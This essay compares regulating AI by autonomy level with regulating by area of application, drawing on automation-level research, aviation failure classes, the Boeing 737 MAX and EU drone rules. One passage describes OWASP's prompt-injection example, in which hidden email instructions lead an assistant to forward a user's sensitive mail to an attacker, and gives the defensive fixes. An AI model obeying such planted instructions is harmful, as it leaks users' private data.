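# Regulating AI by Level of Autonomy or by Area of Application

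## Two ways to sort AI systems for regulation

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort systems into classes and attach heavier duties to some classes than to others. One way is to sort by autonomy, meaning how far a system decides and acts without a human approving its actions or being able to intervene. The best-known example is the levels of driving automation, which run from a car with no automation to one that needs no driver. The other is to sort by application, meaning what people use the system for. The most prominent example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

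Whether regulators sort systems by autonomy or by area of application makes little difference for much software. It matters more for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line, because the same agent can work in almost any sector, with close supervision or none.

### Why regulators classify at all

The provider of a system in a high class may have to pay for testing, documentation, logging and an outside assessment, and the organisation that uses it may have to pay to train staff to watch it. The exact cost is unknown. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the European Commission first put the maximum cost of complying with the AI Act at €10,000 per company, and later accepted that several of its estimates could be too low. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a lobby group for technology companies,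 cites the Commission's own analysis for a cost of up to €319,000 at the outset and €150,000 a year afterwards for a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system. The group was arguing for lighter rules, so it had reason to quote the upper bound. But a firm facing even a fraction of that cost will care a good deal about which class its product is put in.

Supervision also costs money. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, advises regulators to match the frequency of inspections and the resources spent on them to the level of risk. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) gives the general reasoning, which is that rules targeting the riskiest activities lower the burden on other activities.

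A regulator who sorts systems this way can miss a dangerous system by putting it in a low class, or raise a false alarm by putting a harmless system in a high one.

### The terms

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. Risk combines how severe a harm would be with how likely it is. A program that holds the password to a hospital's live patient records presents a hazard even if it never deletes anything. The risk depends on how likely a deletion is and whether the hospital keeps backups. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines both words in much the same way. Regulators would like to sort systems by risk, but they cannot observe it directly in a product. Autonomy and application are proxies that are easier to observe.

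Capability is what a system is able to do, regardless of how much freedom it has. Permissions are the tools, accounts, data and networks it can reach. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls them the agent's "action space" and defines them separately from its autonomy. Autonomy has competing definitions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) measures it by how far developers design an agent to run without its user, who may be another AI agent. Under that definition, an agent that is supervised by a second agent at every step could have low autonomy even if no person is involved. For regulation, the relevant oversight is human, so autonomy here means freedom from human approval and intervention.

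The term "AI agent" is even less precisely defined. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition and notes that leading companies emphasize different features. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between goal autonomy, the choice of what to pursue, which the human keeps, and solution autonomy, the choice of how to pursue it, which the human gives to the agent. An AI agent, then, is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own means and using tools.

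A regulator can assign an AI system an autonomy level, based on how work is divided between the human and the system, or an application tier, based on what people use the system for or in which sector. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies, and the duties increase with the risk the Commission expects from that use.

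### Autonomy, capability and permissions vary independently

A system can be highly autonomous without being very capable, though people often assume that the two go together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a robotic lawn mower, which works with great independence but has almost no intelligence.

The opposite case, a capable system allowed little autonomy, is common in industry. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for grading agents at the oil company ExxonMobil on two five-step scales, one for what an agent can do and one for how much autonomy the company allows it. ("Permission" in the title means permitted autonomy, not access to tools and data.) One agent finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can handle the request "find and fix data gaps" from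 diagnosis to repair, which puts it at the fourth step for capability. The company runs it at the third step of autonomy, with a supervisor approving consequential actions, because an unchecked repair can corrupt other data downstream. A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

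Zheng and colleagues cap the autonomy they allow a system according to its capability. That is prudent policy for a company, but it doesn't describe machines in general, as the lawn mower shows.

An agent's permissions can also vary independently of its autonomy. Feng and colleagues compare a hypothetical agent that runs all day in the background with no one watching, but can use only a calculator, with one that has many tools and stops to ask its user for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy, even though it can affect almost nothing.

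An example from OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a catalogue of security weaknesses in applications built on language models, separates the variables more clearly. A personal assistant summarises a user's incoming email, using an extension that can also send mail. An attacker emails the user a message with hidden instructions that trick the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. OWASP lists several fixes, any one of which would prevent the theft. The developer can reduce the assistant's permissions by using an extension that only reads mail or by logging in to the mail service with read-only rights. The developer can also reduce its autonomy by requiring the user to press "send" on every draft. None of these fixes changes how capable the language model is or how easily it can be tricked.

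### A recruiter's tool and a coding agent

Some hiring tools rank job applicants but leave the recruiter to decide whom to interview. A regulator who sorts by autonomy would put such a tool near the bottom because it only advises. One who sorts by application would put it near the top, because the ranking affects people's livelihoods and any bias in it recurs with every vacancy. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the AI Act classes a similar kind of system, one that evaluates a person's creditworthiness, as high-risk.

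A coding agent asked to move a furniture shop's website to a new database may work unattended for hours, editing files, running tests, installing what is missing and trying again when something fails. A regulator who sorts by autonomy would put it near the top, but one who sorts by application would find no sensitive use, because the website isn't used to decide anyone's job, loan or medical treatment. Reed and colleagues note that the AI Act largely doesn't cover systems outside its categories. The general-purpose model inside the agent may still be subject to separate duties.

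The two schemes rank the pair in opposite orders, and neither covers all the facts needed to settle which order is right. Reed and colleagues warn that people who are supposed to decide on an AI's recommendation may approve it without using their own judgement. If the recruiter does that, the tool effectively picks the interviewees. With the same autonomy and application, the coding agent may be working on a copy of the website with no connection to any live system, or it may have the password to the shop's customer records.

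### Five tests of a classification

Five questions serve to test any classification of AI systems, whatever it sorts by:

1. Does it catch the dangerous systems?
2. Does it leave the harmless ones alone?
3. Can an outsider verify the class?
4. Does the class stay right when the system or its use changes?
5. Do the duties attached to the class act on the hazard?

A classification scheme has to both catch dangerous systems and spare harmless ones, since a regulator could do either alone by putting every system in the top or bottom class. Sorting by autonomy alone would put the lawn mower in the same class as the unattended coding agent. Sorting by sector alone would group a program that books a hospital's meeting rooms with one that sets doses. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how rules that rely on technical features cover some harmless products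 and miss some dangerous ones, and adds that companies respond to such rules. Its example is legislation on crops altered with recombinant DNA, a particular technique of genetic engineering. Such rules can encourage what the legal scholar Dan Burk calls "perverse innovations", products that comply with the text of a rule but evade its purpose.

Putting a system in the high class is worthwhile only if the duties prevent more expected harm than they cost. Let *p* be the probability that the system causes a given harm in a year, *h* the cost of that harm, and *e* the share of the expected loss that the duties prevent. Then *e* × *p* × *h* must exceed the yearly cost of the duties. Suppose that cost is €150,000, the upper figure that DIGITALEUROPE cites, and the duties prevent half the loss. The expected harm must then exceed €300,000 a year, even ignoring the initial outlay. Discrimination and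 death are hard to value in euros, and regulators rarely know *p* to within a factor of ten, which is a large part of why they use stand-ins for expected harm.

Verification matters because providers usually classify their own products and benefit from a low classification. The AI Act's classes have been hard to verify. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) cites a study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe of more than 100 AI systems, in which 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk, and 40% could have been either. According to Niestadt, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, wants providers to register or report, where necessary, a finding that their system is not high-risk, so that the finding does not stay inside the company. Autonomy is no easier to check. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out that the field has no standard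 way to classify or measure it. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates, and Zheng and colleagues want criteria clear enough that different reviewers assign similar systems the same level.

A system's classification can also become outdated. A provider may specify customer service as a chatbot's intended purpose, and a user may then paste in forty CVs and ask for the best five. Autonomy can change just as quickly. ExxonMobil could move its data agent from advising to acting under supervision, or back, without changing the agent's capability. An agent's conduct can also shift as interactions accumulate, without anyone deciding to change it, which Reed and colleagues call "runtime behavioural drift". Zheng and colleagues tie levels to observable behaviour and decision-making authority because, they argue, levels based on particular models or benchmarks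 soon go out of date.

The last question is easy to forget, but a regulator can place a system in the right class and still achieve nothing, which is the case where *e* is zero in the arithmetic above. Read-only access would stop the coding agent from wiping the customer records, while a duty to document training data would not. For the recruiter's tool, requiring a human to approve each decision adds little because the recruiter already does so, but testing the rankings for bias would address the hazard. Human oversight, a person's duty and ability to watch a system, correct it and stop it, needs particular care here. Reed and colleagues argue that it is meaningful only where the reviewers can see what the system is doing and have the expertise, authority and practical capacity to act.

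### The case for each scheme

The case for regulating AI by autonomy level rests on human supervision, which may catch an error before it takes effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that agent failures can do greater harm because humans have fewer chances to intervene. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a system gains autonomy only as outside direction and oversight become weaker or less frequent, so its autonomy level shows a regulator how much of that protection has gone. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks agents by how little input they take from users and argues that risk increases with each level. Regulators also do not need to list sensitive sectors in advance, so the rules can cover an unattended agent in any sector, including furniture retail.

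Advocates of application tiers start from the harm a system can do to people. The same ranking method, with the same human check at the end, might waste a viewer's evening if it ranks films badly, but can deprive someone of a career if it ranks job applicants badly. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* similarly argues that regulators should choose which systems to target by what they do and the consequences, without prescribing the technical design, so that the rules can outlast current techniques. Application tiers also cover systems with little or no autonomy, such as a simple scoring formula that a bank clerk consults before refusing a loan.

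## Scales of automation in human-factors research, from 1978

Grading machines by how much they do without a human began in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed the scale that many later ones build on. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Divers were nearing the depths at which they could no longer work safely, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do their jobs alone. The question was how to split the work between an operator on the surface and a computer.

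A prototype at their MIT laboratory split the work between an operator and a computer. The operator guided a mechanical arm onto a nut, recorded a half turn and saved the sequence. The computer then repeated the turn, pulling on the nut each time, until the resistance dropped and the nut was free. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick, or stop everything with a button.

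### Ten levels, from manual to automatic

The table paraphrases the version of the scale that researchers have mostly used since 2000, which *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces.

| Level | What the computer does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses among them |
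| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses from the shortlist |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts or rejects it |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts after a set time unless the human objects | Can veto before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | Has to ask |
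| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | Learns what the computer chooses to report |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | Has no part in the task |

The levels of the original 1978 scale differ mainly in who decides, and even the lowest involves a machine. At that level, the human does everything up to the point where the computer implements the decision. PetroWiki, the online encyclopedia of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, similarly says that the human does the whole task "except for actual operation by machine". Including a machine even at the lowest level makes sense for a mechanical arm on the seabed, which people can't move by hand.

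The steps between levels are not equal. A supervisor who does not respond blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without permission, and the levels differ mainly in how much the human finds out. None of the ten levels describes what happens if the computer is wrong.

Researchers still use the scale to sort software. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to 36 papers on programs that help people explore data and found only five of the ten levels in use. In 20 of the papers, the software offered the user a few options. At the highest level found, the software acted alone and then informed the user.

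### Splitting a task into stages

Most tasks have several parts that a designer can automate separately, but a single scale treats a task as one decision. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, also used ten levels, but built them from four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each level assigns every function to the human, the computer or both. At the level they call "batch processing", the human thinks of the options and picks one, and the computer carries it out, much as an autopilot holds a heading the pilot has set. At "decision support", the computer proposes options too, but the human still chooses. At "supervisory control", the computer does all of this while the human watches and can step in.

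These levels show who does what, but they still form one list. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead divides automation into four stages that correspond to steps in human thinking: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system has four levels rather than one.

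Suppose a hospital patient's blood pressure falls after an operation. Someone or something has to measure the pressure and pulse (acquiring), work out that the patient is bleeding internally (analysing), choose between fluids, a drug and another operation (deciding), and carry out the treatment (acting). One hospital fully automates the first two stages, but a doctor chooses the treatment and gives it by hand. If each stage's automation is scored from 1 to 10, this hospital's profile is 10, 10, 1, 1. In a second hospital, a nurse takes the readings and a doctor makes the diagnosis, then software chooses the drug and dose and a pump delivers the drug, so the profile is 1, 1, 10, 10.

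Both profiles average 5.5, yet the two hospitals need different safeguards. In the first, the main hazard is that the doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis, so the hospital should test the diagnostic software and let the doctor see the raw readings. In the second, the patient can receive a wrong dose that no one chose, so a hard limit on the pump would help more. Grading only the decision, as the 1978 scale mostly does, gives 1 for the first hospital and 10 for the second. These grades distinguish the hospitals but don't show how much the first doctor depends on a machine. The recruiter's tool has a profile like the first hospital's, because it may have fully automated the analysis the recruiter relies on.

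People also need to trust a machine to the right degree, and errors in trust do more damage at the later stages. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) explains that people comply with a proposal when decisions are automated, and rely on what the machine is doing when actions are automated. Someone who trusts the machine more than its reliability warrants will go along with a faulty decision.

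### Why people supervise automation badly

Moving up any of these scales turns a person from a worker into a supervisor. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that people are poorly suited to that job. The paper is mainly about industrial plants that run automatically until something goes wrong. Designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over in an emergency.

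Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots the target and corrects. After a long spell of watching, the expert may have become a beginner again, and has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally and requires more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that feel, which someone who has to act at once cannot do.

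Monitoring is no easier, since experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can take over the watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge thought a human had "an impossible task" when checking the decisions of a computer that was used because it judged better or faster than people do.

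Bainbridge's remedies included letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Bainbridge argued that if a failure could develop within seconds, the response had to be automatic. If that response could not be made reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant should not be built. The most successful automation may also need the most spending on training, because its operators so rarely have to step in.

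People who only supervise automation lose attention and skill, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) count as supervisors people who watch for a critical event, people who decide whether to intervene, and people who accept or reject a computer's actions. The last group would include a recruiter who only approves the tool's ranking.

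Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and experience in industry, while later researchers compared levels of automation directly. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment used a simulated control task in which the automation sometimes failed. People benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the automation worked. They recovered worse from its failures if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Automating the choice among options lowered their workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but barely improved performance. People and computers did worse when they generated the options jointly than when either did so alone.

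Driving studies had similar results. The 2014 review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* found that drivers who turned to other tasks while using either kind of automation were less aware of their surroundings than manual drivers. Inattentive Tesla drivers later made the problem widely known.

### What 18 experiments found

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 studies, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level within a stage, or if it automated a later stage. They ranked the conditions in each study twice, once by degree of automation and once by how well people did, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of pairs of conditions that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the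 share that are in opposite orders. It is +1 if the rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Outcome as automation rises | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

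So a higher degree of automation (DOA) tended to help while the automation worked and to leave people worse off when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate it with software that helps surgeons find their way inside the body. A more automated version should make the surgeon faster and more accurate while it works, but its errors should have more severe consequences.

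The damage seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six studies that crossed this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. At least two of the six had no measure of performance after a failure, so the second figure rests on four studies at most. The pattern is also hard to reconcile with Endsley and Kaber's finding that automating the choice improved awareness. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human-Machine System Performance* (2014) gives the pattern some support. In that experiment, people responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found and identified a target but left them to release the weapon than when it did everything.

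In the pooled results, each step up in automation seemed to bring some extra risk. There was no sign of the middle level that some researchers had hoped would give most of the benefit with little of the risk. But tau measures only how consistently the order holds, not how much worse people get, and the pooled studies could not measure the distance between one level and the next. A regulator could use these results to argue that supervision weakens as automation rises, but not to decide that level 6 is acceptable and level 7 is not.

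The evidence also suggests that people are worst at watching a system when it does the most. This casts doubt on the most obvious duty to attach to a high level of automation, having a person watch the system. Alarms, regular practice and automatic shutdown, all of which Bainbridge discussed, depend less on constant attention.

### The nuclear control room

In 2018 Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, that only four of those 18 studies tested anyone other than students. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any of the six measures in the pooled analysis. With more automation, airline pilots did better in routine work, while military staff working outside their own field did worse. None of the four studies found that more automation hurt performance after a failure, although at least two had no figure for performance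 after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that levels of automation might predict performance on simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but saw little evidence that they did so in complex work.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. Software guided the crews through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system. One condition was manual, and three others automated progressively more of the procedure. In the failure scenario, a valve did not close. Crews did not handle the fault worse with more automation, and their awareness scores improved.

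Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve broke while the software guiding the crews kept working. Working software may well help people deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software itself gives a wrong instruction or becomes unavailable. This objection is strong because the experiment did not create the condition under which the theory predicts harm.

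They also objected that the awareness test asked operators how important various plant readings were, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. With eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt further out of the loop as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning discounted those ratings because the performance measures showed no effect.

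In their reply, Wickens and colleagues defended the theory but did not supply the missing evidence. They conceded that their 18 studies included few professionals in realistic settings, and called the question open. The gap may matter less for AI agents than for reactors, because an office worker who begins to supervise an agent after an hour's introduction is probably more like the students than like a licensed reactor operator.

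### Whether to keep the levels

Some practitioners had already tried levels and dropped them. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had written policies around a simple ladder of automation levels. But pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system on and off separately, in combinations that do not form a ladder. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. Oil-drilling engineers had a similar experience. After a group of specialists had discussed the levels over five or six meetings, a software architect at the oil services company Schlumberger asked at a 2014 workshop whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes.

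The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, recommended in 2012 that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that the levels made designers focus too much on the computer and too little on how it works with its operator, and that the best division of work between the two can change during a mission. In 2013 Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues criticised the idea that autonomy has only one dimension. They distinguished between a machine's ability to manage without help and its freedom from outside control, which a single scale does not separate.

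In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called the 1978 scale "mind-limiting" because it assumes that humans lose control as computers do more. He proposed separate scales for automation and human control, and wanted designers to aim for high levels of both. A phone camera combines them when it sets the focus and exposure but leaves the photographer to choose the picture. If Shneiderman is right, a regulator who counts automated functions will wrongly flag systems that people still control well.

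David Kaber, who had helped build the 1999 scale, defended levels in 2018 while accepting much of the criticism. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he admitted that individual experiments conflict and that the predictions are imprecise, but considered levels handy and the best guide researchers could offer designers. He did not want to discard them without a replacement, and cited the levels of driving automation as evidence that people find them useful. He also called for more detailed models. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could address some of Kaber's concerns.

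Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that finer levels would help, because each new distinction needs data on how people perform, and 65 years of research had not produced enough even for the coarse levels. They also thought levels left out questions designers face, such as whether an operator should deal with many automated agents separately or through one agent that coordinates them.

This objection is weaker against regulators, who can use a few coarse classes if each carries different duties. The airlines' objection is harder for them to answer. Pilots change the combination of automated functions during a flight, and a user can do the same with an AI agent by letting it edit files freely but requiring approval before it sends an email. A regulator who assigns that agent a single level has to decide which of its functions the level describes.

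## Aviation: classes by severity of failure and by autonomy

Civil aviation avoids part of this problem by grading each function of an aircraft separately, according to the worst that could happen if it failed. On paper, the grade does not depend on how much the function does without the pilots. For drones, regulators have added a limit on autonomy, and the EU's aviation safety agency is developing a scale of autonomy for AI.

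### From no effect to catastrophic

An aircraft manufacturer lists the ways each function can fail, including acting when it should not, and puts each failure into one of five classes. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the effects that define each class and how rare such failures must be. The software levels in the last column come from DO-178C, an industry standard for airborne software that the FAA recognises.

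| Class of failure | Worst effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Possible injuries, or much more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | B |
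| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |

Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, for a total of 3 million hours. At these limits, a given major failure could happen 30 times a year across the fleet, a hazardous one about once every three years, and a catastrophic one about once every 330 years. The FAA also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe.

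Probabilities of this kind suit parts that wear out, such as valves and sensors. Software fails because someone specified or wrote it wrongly, and nobody can test every state of a complex program. The FAA therefore accepts evidence that the manufacturer developed the software with care, and expects more care where a malfunction would do more damage. DO-178C has no objectives at level E, 26 at level D, 62 at level C and 71 at level A. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

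Like application tiers, these classes depend on consequences, but they are much narrower than sectors. A screen that shows films to passengers has no effect on safety, while one that shows airspeed to pilots may need level A or B software.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The effect of a failure often depends on how the pilots respond. If a manufacturer can show that pilots would notice a fault and correct it in time, it can rate the fault by the harm that remains after the correction. The fault's class then depends on a prediction about human behaviour, and that prediction was badly wrong for the 737 MAX.

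The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it relied on one sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. It would rank at about level 7 or 8 on the 1978 scale, since it acted without permission and pilots had to infer its action from a turning wheel and the feel of the controls.

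Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board, lists the assumptions behind that rating. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. They would immediately use trim to remove the extra force on the control column. If the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes cutting off the electric trim. Boeing told the board that it based these assumptions on FAA guidance and used them for all its models.

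Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabilizer's movement, not the faults that could cause it. A false reading from the sensor also shakes the pilot's control column and sets off warnings that the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, after MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both crews had to deal with the other alerts while MCAS was acting. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses.

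The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew survived the same fault in the same aircraft. They pulled back on the column within seconds, much as Boeing expected, but took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, which Boeing had counted on pilots to diagnose quickly. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told them what to do.

The rating allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited that design. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that Indonesia's final report on the crash listed the single sensor among nine contributing factors. The MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by then, so one faulty sensor is a rate of 2 failures per million flight hours. That is well within the limit for a major failure but 20 times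 the limit for a hazardous one, although a single event is weak evidence for a rate.

The "major" rating also implied a level of crew reliability that nobody had measured. Suppose an unwanted activation happens once in 100,000 flight hours, the most the class allows, and destroys the aircraft whenever the crew fails to stop it. To keep such crashes below one in a billion flight hours, crews would have to fail less than once in 10,000 activations. A few simulator sessions can't establish a failure rate that low. The NTSB examined three flights with unwanted activations, and two of them crashed.

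### What Boeing knew, and what the FAA changed

The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that Boeing had evidence against its own rating. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing cited the test repeatedly in internal documents from 2015 but did not tell the FAA about it, and no rule specifically required it to.

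The inquiry also found that in 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing function. They noted in the minutes that presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorized to do certification work for the FAA approved the plan, from which Boeing stood to gain. Boeing later pointed out that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS, but according to the minutes, that name was only for internal use.

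In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and increased the maximum movement of the stabilizer in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing reassessed the hazard in a simulator and kept MCAS in the same class. About three hours after the managers' approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot did.

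Investigators still disagreed about how much blame the pilots deserved. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the second crash to MCAS and traced the false reading to an electrical fault. The NTSB (2023) agreed about the role of MCAS but blamed the reading on an impact, most likely with a bird, and said the Ethiopian report had neglected human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the board as arguing that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. That may be true, but a severity rating depends on what crews will almost always do. The flight data suggest that the crew cut off the electric trim, as the procedure required, and later turned it back on while struggling with the heavy controls.

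An FAA office began reviewing MCAS between the crashes. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the office's unfinished draft found that Boeing had met every certification requirement but implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction time were faulty. Both could be true because the requirements allowed those assumptions.

The FAA's 2024 guidance is stricter. Under it, manufacturers who rely on crew action should verify that pilots will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to respond in time, and should consider what happens if they don't. But the FAA still considers it unfeasible to estimate crew error numerically. Once specialists are satisfied that the warning is recognisable and the workload acceptable, the manufacturer can treat the crew's action as successful, so the calculation still gives the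 crew a failure rate of zero.

Autonomy therefore affects the severity class indirectly. If no pilot can intervene, the manufacturer has to rate the failure by what the machine does without human correction.

### Drones: where the flight goes

A small drone carries no one, so its danger depends mostly on what is beneath and around it. The EU's drone regulation, 2019/947, divides flights into three categories. Flights in the open category need no prior authorisation, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay below 120 metres and away from crowds, and normally remain in the pilot's sight. The certified category covers the riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, which are regulated much like crewed flights. Most flights in between fall into the specific category, for which the operator usually has to assess the risk and get an authorisation.

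The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, from a group of national aviation authorities called JARUS. It combines the risk to people on the ground with the risk of hitting another aircraft to give an assurance level from I to VI. In version 2.5, published in 2024, the ground risk class starts from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. The operator can lower the class with measures such as a parachute. The air risk class runs from *a*, where the drone is very unlikely to meet another aircraft, to *d*, where an encounter is most likely.

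The worse of the two risks, ground or air, sets the assurance level. The level is the larger of *G* − 1 and *A*, where *G* is the final ground risk class and *A* is 1, 2, 4 or 6 for air risk class *a*, *b*, *c* or *d* respectively. A flight with a ground risk class above 7 belongs in the certified category.

The table compares two flights by the same drone, one over farmland and one over a suburb. The drone is 2.5 metres across and flies at up to 30 metres per second, 100 metres above the ground and out of its pilot's sight. The airspace is uncontrolled, and a parachute lowers the ground risk class by one.

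| Step | Farmland | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | 40 | 3,000 |
| Ground risk class at the start | 4 | 6 |
| Ground risk class with the parachute (*G*) | 3 | 5 |
| Air risk class | *b* | *c* |
| Larger of *G* − 1 and *A* | Both are 2 | Both are 4 |
| Assurance level | II | IV |
| Target for loss of control, per flight hour | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

The drone, its software and its pilot are the same on both flights, but the suburban flight has to be a hundred times more reliable. At level II the operator can mostly declare that it meets the safety objectives, while at level IV the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to verify the drone's design. Reducing only the ground risk or only the air risk doesn't help the suburban operator. For example, a better parachute that lowered the ground risk class to 4 would still leave the flight at level IV because of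 the air risk.

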